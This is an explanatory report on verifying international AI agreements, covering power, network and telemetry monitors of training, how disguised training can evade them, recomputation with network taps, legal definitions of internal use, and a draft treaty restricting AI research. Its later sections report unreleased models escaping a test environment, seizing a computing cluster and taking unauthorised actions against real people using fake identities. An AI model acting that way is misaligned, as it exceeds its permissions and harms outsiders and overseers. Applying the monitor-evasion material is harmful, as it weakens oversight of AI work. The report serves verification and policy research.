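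A power meter seems an obvious check on these accounts, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain why it is a weak one. The power a machine draws is

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r the energy each one takes, and P₀ the power for everything else, such as cooling. The meter shows only P. Since r depends on the kind of work, the same reading could come from a few expensive operations or many cheap ones.

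In the worst case measured on Nvidia's A100 chips, a verifier with only a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 1 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. If the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to as little as 0.059. At a site with 20,000 chips, that would still leave room for hidden work equal to the full capacity of about 1,200 chips.

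Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that smaller projects are not inspected. They list six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need the least preparation, and a defector did more than any instrument to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. But how well these two methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get round the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress on them.

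### Why training leaves traces

In large-scale training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work through different data. Each group calculates how the weights should change, then the groups exchange and combine their results so that the copies stay the same. The chips draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results, so power use rises and falls about once a second. When groups of chips run a finished model, each group answers its own requests as they arrive and does not need to communicate with the others.

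Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference in network traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes for each weight, one set of updates takes up 1.34 trillion bytes. A node, meaning a group of closely connected chips, has to send and receive that much. If it does so every ten seconds, its traffic with other nodes averages

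2 × 1.34 × 10¹² / 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second

or very roughly 10¹¹. When the same model answers requests, only the text has to travel. A node of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes a token, needs

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second

Training therefore takes about 100,000 times as much communication between nodes as inference does.

A bandwidth cap between these figures would let a node answer requests but make it almost useless for large-scale training. At 10 million bytes a second, about seven times what inference needs, a single exchange of updates would take three days instead of ten seconds or less. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else.

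Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on two nodes with two A100 chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 billion bytes a second between the nodes, and text generation only about 10,000. Image generation peaked at 700,000, close to their limit of 1 million, so a limit designed for text might flag other lawful work. They also tested a published training method that cut total traffic to about a hundredth. It still produced bursts far above the limit, and the monitor detected it.

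The trial confirmed the expected difference on a very small scale. Its monitoring software ran on the machines of the operator, who could easily falsify the results, so an international agreement would need equipment that the operator could not alter. Loading a model onto the chips also briefly exceeded the limit, and the rules would have to allow for that. A limit on communication between nodes does not restrict training that fits inside one node, and better methods of training over slow links might eventually work within the limit.

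### Looking for training in chip readings and power use

A verifier could also look for signs of training in measurements of the chips, without interfering with the network. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including temperature, power and memory use, sampled once a second. None of these readings reveals the model or its data. They built a classifier from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip to separate training from inference and other work. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of the work that was not training.

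The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on. In the hardest test, the people disguising the training had studied the previous version of the classifier, and the new version had not seen their disguise. Detection rates in that test ranged from 43% to 87%. Disguised training on several chips at once was easier to catch, with detection rates of at least 99.6%, which is encouraging because large models need many chips. However, the readings come from hardware that the operator controls, so these results hold only if the operator cannot falsify the readings.

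Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this weakness by clamping their own current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. The probe took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen.

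Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four kinds of disguised training. They tested a classifier on each kind after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training in three cases, but only 48 to 88% in the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the moment when the weights change raised the fourth figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, which would be a serious drawback for anyone in a race. This evidence comes from one chip, though, and a verifier who relied on such probes would need continuing access to the inside of the servers.

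A meter on the power supply to a whole building would be less intrusive, but its readings would mix the work of thousands of chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the once-a-second rhythm in simulated readings of this kind. The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Their method divides the record into overlapping 16-second pieces and finds the path through them that gives the highest score

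V = (ΣL − m) / N

where L measures how far the chosen frequency stands out in each piece, m is the total number of small steps the frequency moves between pieces, and N is the number of pieces. Training scores well because one frequency stands out in piece after piece and moves slowly. A simulated record of inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

In five-minute records, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate (the share of compliant cases wrongly flagged) of 1%. Only one of the eight types of disguise tested was effective, and its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute records. But real training runs last much longer than five minutes, and by combining a day's records, the method caught 87% of the runs with the strongest disguise at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Longer monitoring would have caught almost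 none of the remaining 13%. In small-scale training, this disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

These figures may not hold in a real data centre. The researchers had no measurements from one, so they built their own model of how inference uses power. The meter detects a rhythm that some batches of inference, and even the chips' own power controls, can also produce. The method searched only for cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it would need adjusting for a model with ten-second steps, like the one in the network example.

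*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of training. Kimpson tested it on one H200 GPU with a small model of 168 million weights. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Over a day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

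The monitor depends heavily on its reference recordings. When Kimpson left the chip's idle periods out of them, the monitor raised an alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle. That mistake would be obvious, but if an operator corrupted the recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the recordings being made and regularly test the monitor with training of their own. Kimpson declared only one model's inference and idle time, while a large company would have to declare and record far more. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not by itself show a violation.

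### When most alarms are false

If violations are rare, even an accurate method can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose an agreement covers 500 clusters and the verifier tests each once a day, with the 0.1% false-alarm rate from the simulated facility meter. If every operator complies, the verifier can expect

500 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 180

false alarms a year, or one every two days. If five operators also start disguised training runs that year, and the meter catches 87% of them, it will find about four. Only about one alarm in 40 would then be real.

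Most of the other methods would do worse. At the 3% false-alarm rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, the same daily tests would produce about 5,600 false alarms a year. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours, which is too little evidence for a reliable rate. If it raised alarms at that rate on every chip at a 20,000-chip site, it would raise about 2,300 an hour.

A second check could remove most false alarms. If it wrongly confirmed only 1% of them, the 180 would fall to about two. This assumes that the two checks make mistakes for different reasons. A lawful job whose power use has a regular rhythm might trigger false alarms from both a meter on the building and a probe on one of its chips, so the second check should preferably measure something other than power.

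### Checking what the chips computed

Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, could provide such a check. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system in which the operator's confidential data never leave the building:

1. Taps on the cables into each group of chips turn all the traffic into hashes (short fingerprints of the data) and send only these to the verifier.
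2. The operator keeps the data, with a record of which model, software and hardware handled each request.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator enters the matching data into a sealed set of computers on the site.
4. These computers check the data against the hashes, run the declared model again on the same input, and compare the result with the original output.
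5. If everything matches, the verifier receives only a confirmation. If not, the two sides investigate.

The first steps resemble the sealed records of drone attacks that Gubrud and Altmann proposed. Recomputation can test whether the declared model produced the output, whereas sealing could not show that a drone record was true.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Each has its own computers in the sealed area, and no result leaves unless they agree. The operator can also check that the taps transmit only hashes, by using a simple glass splitter on the optical fibre to copy everything they send out.

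Checking a random sample keeps the cost down. If a share f of the records is false, the chance that n samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, 300 samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the site handled a million requests or a billion. If only 0.01% are false, the verifier needs about 30,000 samples for the same chance. The method is therefore good at catching a cheat who does a lot of forbidden work, but much less so when the cheat needs only a few answers.

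Recomputation also requires that the same input always give the same output. This is difficult because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that inference on Nvidia chips can be exactly repeatable, provided the software avoids one class of operations. The operator has to record the type of chip, the weights, the software and how the chips divided up the work. Checking enough samples would then take only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however large the site.

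Some of the hardware already exists. Stock exchanges, for example, use network taps to record trades. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data centre's links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps on its internal links, which carry far more data, would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5%. The internal taps could record the exchange of updates during training, but engineers don't yet know whether the taps can split such fast signals without disrupting them.

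The whole system is much less mature than its parts. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give a detailed design for a device on the data centre's outside links. They think a small team could build it in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of hidden work out of the data centre unnoticed, but it would not stop the work itself. Amodo is building a pilot with taps and recomputation on one rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

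Disputes would arise even with a finished system. A failed match could come from cheating, a software fault or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory. Cankaya warns in a system overview that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but that cheating would be less risky if operators could blame every anomaly on a fault. The parties would have to agree beforehand how an investigation would proceed and how much more the operator must reveal at each stage.

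### Training is not the same as research

Most of these methods are meant to distinguish training from inference. That suits an agreement that bans large training runs but lets companies keep using their existing models. An agreement that restricted deployment but not research would need a different distinction, because research and deployment can each involve either training or inference.

| Activity | What the chips mostly do | Stage |
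|---|---|---|
| Trying out a new model design | Small training runs | Research |
| Training a large new model | Training | Development |
| Reinforcement learning | Inference, with regular updates to the weights | Development |
| Measuring a new model's abilities | Inference | Testing |
| AI agents running experiments for their developer | Inference, plus any training they start | Research and deployment at once |
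| Serving customers | Inference | Deployment |
| Updating a model already in service | Training | Deployment |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference. If the attempts take nine minutes and the update takes one, a monitor that checked at a random moment would find inference 90% of the time, even though all ten minutes are part of training. This overlap matters more as developers get more of their improvements from work done after the main training run.

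Sarbakysh and Moskvin give reinforcement learning as one reason network limits might fail, but they did not test it. The limits might still work in some cases. If the nodes in the DeepSeek example exchanged a full set of updates every ten minutes instead of every ten seconds, their traffic would average about 4.5 billion bytes a second, still about 3,000 times what inference needs. It is not known whether forms of reinforcement learning that need less communication could produce a dangerous model.

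AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the mismatch worse. A developer could use many copies of a model to write code and plan experiments, and a power meter would give much the same reading as if the copies were answering customers. Better sensors cannot settle whether such work counts as research or deployment, or who may use an unreleased model.

These methods largely miss small-scale use. Those of Baker and colleagues begin to apply at thousands of chips, far more than the 72 in the node from the network example. At a speed near the top of the current range, that node would handle about 62 billion tokens a day, or about 0.3% of what Denain and colleagues estimated GPT-5 could produce on all of OpenAI's hardware. If the two models were equally capable, the node would be equivalent to more than 20,000 of their 7 million "digital workers".

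The other parties to an agreement also have less time to respond to a forbidden deployment than to a forbidden training run. If a verifier discovers a three-month training run on its second day, they have almost three months before the model is finished, whereas a deployed model discovered on its second day has already been in use for a day.

Recomputation partly answers these objections. In his system overview, Cankaya considers the share of training and inference too coarse a measure for many rules, and wants evidence that identifies each piece of work. If an agreement had a list of approved models, the verifier could use recomputation to check whether one of them had produced each sampled answer. An answer from any other model would fail the check, whether the request came from a customer or the developer's own staff. In a similar example from Amodo, a company proves that the model helping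 with its internal AI research is one that has passed certain tests.

The computers in the sealed area could also examine people's requests to the model, perhaps using another AI model to read them. Suppose an agreement lets a developer test an unapproved model but not put it to work, and the verifier samples 300 requests. Of these, 290 are questions from a test that the developer declared in advance, which the computers can confirm by comparing the texts. The other ten ask the model to repair the company's training software. They could be part of another test or come from an engineer using the model for real work, and the text may be the same in both cases. It would help if the developer had to declare every test beforehand and stay below a fixed number of requests. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly combines permitted purposes with limits on quantity.

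This would mean letting the sealed computers handle model weights and private conversations, which are far more sensitive than data on a building's power use. Governments would have to be confident that nothing could leak. Recomputation also works only at sites with taps. The 671-billion-weight model takes up about 1.3 trillion bytes and fits on a single disk, so someone could carry a copy to an undeclared building and run it on a few dozen chips, where a verifier would have no records to sample.

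## Models used inside a company before release

Public release is a poor marker of when an AI model moves from research to fielded capability, because a developer's own staff can put the model to work long before the public can use it, and some of these models never go on sale. An agreement that restricted deployment could still use release as its marker, because release is easy to verify. Anyone can note the date and try the model, whereas power meters in a data centre cannot show whether a request is part of a test or of real work. Release also matters in itself because it makes the model available to criminals.

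### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage internal systems. It announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. It decided not to make the model generally available, mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

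By then, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the model was "widely deployed within Anthropic" for research, model training and security, often as an autonomous agent on tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. The company says the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software. A government with such a model could have kept the flaws secret and used them for attacks without violating an agreement that restricted models only after public release.

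Anthropic did give some outsiders access, but only for cybersecurity. Its *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and seven other launch partners, and mentions more than 40 further organisations. Anthropic called this a "gated research preview", but it set prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and covered up to $100 million of the cost itself. The word "research" described the terms of access more than the work, since the partners were using the model to protect real systems.

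The US government soon opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. One reported reason was a shortage of computing power, which Anthropic denied in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

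Formal restrictions came in June and applied to the next model, which Anthropic released in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked risky work in biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted for a few trusted partners. An outsider who tested only Fable 5 would have underestimated what the partners' version could do.

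On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Anthropic took both models down. Two weeks later the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 by letter for approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

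The June order regulated use inside a company without having to decide whether that use was research. American export law can treat access by a foreign national as an export even if that person is in California, so the government could restrict use of the model based on users' nationality. Other countries could see that Fable 5 was no longer publicly available, but not whether Anthropic's American staff still used it.

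### Work that a developer can call research

In August Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company also told Axios that Model 2 was one of many "exploratory versions" it trains and evaluates as part of its "standard R&D process". Both descriptions may be accurate. But if an agreement left research unrestricted without defining it, a developer could describe such a model to inspectors as exploratory while its engineers kept using it heavily for coding and other work.

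Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) notes. A model could do months of work between reports, and a less open company might publish none.

Government reviews that depend on release have the same gap. That month the White House and leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework that lets a company give the government a model for up to 30 days before launch. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials wanted models as close to launch-ready as possible, and that employees' access would be limited and logged during the review. This might interrupt internal use for a month, but staff could have used the model for much longer by then. A model like Model 2 would not trigger a review at all,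 because it would have no launch.

OpenAI's work on mathematics problems shows how testing a model and using it can be the same activity. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all by an internal model, and withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems. Unsolved problems are a good test of a model's ability because it cannot have memorised the answers. The answers were also new mathematics that other people could use, so the model had done real work while nobody outside the company could run it.

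Very little of this effort would have been visible from outside. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. If all 4,000 problems took that long, the total would equal about 17 sessions running continuously for a month. People learned of the results because OpenAI wanted to publish them. An earlier batch of ten, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, included work on lattice cryptography, where a government might prefer to keep a discovery secret.

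### How laws define deployment

Lawmakers have dealt with internal use in several ways, and a hypothetical case makes their definitions easier to compare. In this case, 5,000 employees of a large developer use a new model every day for engineering, but no customer has access to it.

Two main events bring AI under the European Union's AI Act of 2024. "Placing on the market" means the "first making available" of a system or general-purpose model on the EU market. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to someone for first use, or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The Act exempts models and systems that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research and testing before either event, but not testing in real-world conditions.

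The developer in the example has not supplied the model to anyone, so it has not placed the model on the market in the ordinary sense. If some of the engineers work in Munich, however, the coding tool built on the model is arguably in service there. The exemption for science would not apply, because the engineers are building products. Under an explanatory passage in the Act, a general-purpose model also counts as placed on the market if its maker puts its own system containing the model into service. The same passage excludes "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this exclusion covers engineers who use the model to write code for a product on sale. Even if the tool is in service, most of the Act's duties for systems concern high-risk uses such as hiring, and writing software is not one of them.

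The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only treaty among these examples. It exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention does not specify who a system must be available to. A tool that 5,000 people use every day seems to be available for use, so the developer would probably lose the exemption. Losing it would change little in practice, because the convention binds governments and leaves them considerable freedom in how they deal with private companies.

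California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines deploying a model as making it available to a "third party", so the model in the example is not deployed. But the law also treats internal use as dangerous. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", in the text published by Counsel Stack. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review risks before they deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". They must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not set a numerical threshold for "extensively", though 5,000 daily users would surely qualify.

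New York's legislature chose a broader definition of deployment when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. In that version, to deploy a model meant "to use a frontier model" or to make it available to others, with exceptions for work such as developing and evaluating it. Using a model internally for product engineering would have counted as deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, so the two states should now treat internal use in much the same way.

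As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require large developers to publish a framework covering "deployment and internal-use decisions", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a sponsor. According to PolicyRisk, the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or limit development, deployment or internal use if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress has not passed the bill.

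| Rule | Has the developer deployed the model? | Duties that reach internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not, unless the staff tool is in service in the EU | Few for a coding tool |
| Council of Europe convention | Probably, because employees can use it | Each government decides |
| California's SB 53 | No | A published framework and regular risk summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes, for product engineering | The same as for a release |
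| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | The bill lists internal use separately | A published framework, and possible emergency orders |

These definitions handle staged release better than purely internal use. Mythos Preview's first outside partner was a third party under California's definition, and it used the model to protect software rather than to evaluate the model for Anthropic. Calling the arrangement a research preview would probably not have changed how the definition applied. Giving a first European partner access would similarly have raised the question of whether the model had been placed on the market.

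California's approach is the most useful for a treaty because it gives internal use its own name and duties. Negotiators would not have to agree whether coding with an unreleased model is research. They would still need a threshold, since some internal use is necessary for testing. For example, Anthropic's safety assessment of Mythos Preview relied partly on reports from employees who had tried it.

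### Signs of internal use

A treaty partner has fewer ways to check a threshold than a domestic regulator does. The regulator can demand records, question staff under oath and punish false answers. The partner has to work through another government, which may gain from a violation. This limitation matters more for some of the five possible markers than for others.

| Marker | Who can observe it | How a domestic regulator could check | How a treaty partner could check |
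|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | The developer | Inspect account records | Audit agreed totals, or interview current and former staff |
| Volume of inference | The developer and any company that hosts the model | Demand usage logs and bills | Meter or sample the work at declared data centres |
| Access to outside systems | The developer and the owners of those systems | Inspect network logs and require incident reports | Collect records from companies in its own country |
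| Use in the developer's own research | The developer's researchers | Examine code and experiment records | Study publications, interview staff and use intelligence |
| Copies sent abroad | The sender, the recipient and perhaps the host country | Require export licences | Inspect servers on its own territory |

Counting users is simple but can mislead when the model works as an agent. Fifty engineers running 100 copies each have as many copies at work as 5,000 employees running one each. A limit on internal use would therefore have to cover running copies as well as users.

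The volume of inference reflects both, but it may be small. Suppose each of the 5,000 employees uses 20 million tokens a day, or 100 billion in total. If each chip processes 10,000 tokens a second, which is near the top of the current range, about 120 chips could do the work. At a tenth of that speed, it would take about 1,200 chips, or a quarter of one per cent of the 480,000 that Denain and colleagues attributed to OpenAI. Satellite images would show nothing unusual, so a partner would need access to the data centre's records.

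Important results can take even less computation. OpenAI valued the tokens that produced its ten earlier results at roughly $2,000. That would buy 2 billion tokens at a dollar per million, well below what leading developers charge for their best models, and the same 120 chips could produce them in about half an hour.

Access to outside systems resembles the ABM Treaty's line at field testing, because in both cases something leaves the laboratory and other people may notice. It is the only one of the five markers that outsiders can observe without the developer's help. But tests can produce the same sign as deployment. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models affected outside systems during the company's own testing, according to IFP, an American think tank. Nolan reports that in separate trials by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had given the models internet access, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's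 GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Some involved fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The owner of an outside system may record such an action without being able to tell whether a person or a model took it, or which model it was.

A developer's use of a model in its own research is harder to observe, and it may matter most to a rival state. IFP warns that it could widen the gap between the models a company uses and those available to everyone else. Such use is difficult to infer from unusually fast progress, even for developers. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend and attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It also concluded that the model did not greatly change the risks from automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. A foreign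 government trying to verify a proposed limit on automated research would have far less evidence.

If a developer sends a copy of its model abroad, the receiving government could inspect servers on its territory and compare what it finds with the sender's declarations. This would not cover people who use the model over the internet, since that doesn't require a local copy of the weights. If a developer kept its model out of a rival's territory altogether, as an American company might do with China, the rival would have nothing to inspect.

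Combining several limits would make evasion harder. An agreement might allow a developer to try an unapproved model for up to 30 days, with at most 200 users and 1,000 running copies and no access to outside systems, and count anything beyond that as deployment. The model with 5,000 daily users would exceed the user limit on its first day. Mythos Preview would have reached the time limit on 26 March at the latest, 12 days before Anthropic announced it. These limits would give earlier notice than waiting for release, but only to someone who could read the company's logs.

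The US government does not yet share its own thresholds. According to Nolan, the government has no plans to publish the voluntary framework, and the tests that decide which models the framework covers may be classified. Another state could not check a limit without knowing what it was. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation.

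Much of OpenAI's mathematical work might have fitted within such limits. A handful of researchers could have supervised 17 sessions for a month while staying far below 200 users or 1,000 copies, and the model would not have needed outside systems to write proofs. The chemical convention accepts a similar risk by exempting small laboratories. Negotiators could set lower limits for AI, but ordinary tests of a new model would then start to exceed them.

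## Proposals to limit AI research rather than deployment

Limits on internal use would still let a developer finish and test a dangerous model. Some researchers think stopping at that point would be too late, and want governments to prevent certain models from being made at all. Under their proposals, people could keep using existing AI models, but governments would restrict the training and research that lead to stronger ones. This puts the line in nearly the opposite place from the Outer Space Treaty, which allows everything up to the launch.

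### Why stop at training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of this kind for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They fear such a system could pursue goals its developers never chose, and that nobody could stop it.

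A model like that might do harm before anyone deployed it. In July 2026, for example, unreleased OpenAI models affected outside systems during tests. According to IFP, they had broken out of a closed environment and taken over one of the company's computing clusters.

Verification is another reason to restrict the training of new models. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors can check whether someone is creating a new model much more easily than whether someone is using an existing model for dangerous work. Once a dangerous model exists, an agreement has to control both its use and further training, which requires more invasive inspections.

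This argument was stronger when they made it. In August 2025 they thought existing models probably could not speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If the treaty took effect now, the models it left in use might be able to do some of the research it forbade, in which case inspectors would have to watch inference from the start.

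### What the MIRI draft allows and forbids

The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approved methods and inspectors' consent |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model made before the agreement, with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
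| Running existing models | Allowed, at a declared site if the cluster exceeds 16 H100 chips |

The upper limit is below what leading developers already used in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit would prevent anyone from training another like it, though its owners could keep running it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

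Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. On the draft's assumptions they perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, so they would reach the monitoring threshold in

10²² / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁵ seconds

or about a week. Reaching 10²⁴ would take them two years, which is why the draft can leave such small clusters alone.

Better algorithms would gradually undo this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After t years, a developer could match a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations with only

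10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

The 16 chips would then need 81 days after two years of progress, and about a week after a little over four. A single discovery can also save years of progress at once. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research as well as training:

- methods that make general-purpose models much more capable, or much cheaper to train
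- methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

Suppose a hospital group trains a model to find tumours in scans. The first version takes 5 × 10²¹ operations, or less than four days on 16 chips, and needs no approval. The second takes 3 × 10²³, or about two weeks on 256 chips. To train it, the group must use a declared data centre, let the technical body's staff examine its code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts, so either country's inspectors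 could hold up a harmless project for commercial or political reasons.

Six programmers with eight H100 chips are testing a way to train general language models with a tenth of the usual computation. Each test takes 10²⁰ operations and lasts about three and a half hours. They own too few chips to fall under the monitoring system, and each test is a hundredth of the size that needs approval. The draft still forbids the project because of what the programmers are trying to find out. If the hospitals' engineers discovered the same method by accident, they would have to report it through a secure channel.

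### Watching the researchers

Inspectors who watched only chips would miss the six programmers, so the draft also relies on watching people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

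Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the restricted topics. The United States and China would interview people who had worked on those topics, possibly with an official from the researcher's own government present. They would also track where these people worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Anyone who reported a violation could receive asylum, along with their family. Offering researchers other work has a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects.

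Inspectors can also check code against the list of approved methods. An unfamiliar technique in the code for a lawful training run would suggest that someone had done forbidden research, but a careful violator would use the new technique only at a hidden site.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours of approval. But an executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, by contrast, the Western parties could outvote Iran. A refusal would look suspicious, but a government might also refuse in order to protect unrelated military secrets.

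A small pool of experts makes verification easier only while the research depends on them. If AI agents can do most of the work, a few people could run a project that once needed hundreds, leaving inspectors with fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference to see what the agents had been doing, which Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

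### Objections to restricting research

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop people from doing, teaching, publishing or funding prohibited research. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that capabilities come from both computing power and algorithms, so a limit on only one would let progress continue through the other. They also point to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produced it.

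Secrecy about nuclear weapons design is a limited precedent for restricting AI research. In 1979 the American government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy was constitutional. Methods for training AI also have many more peaceful uses than the design of a bomb. Scientists do sometimes accept limits on research, as biologists did at the 1975 Asilomar conference when they agreed not to do certain genetic experiments, but those limits were voluntary and much narrower than the ones proposed for AI.

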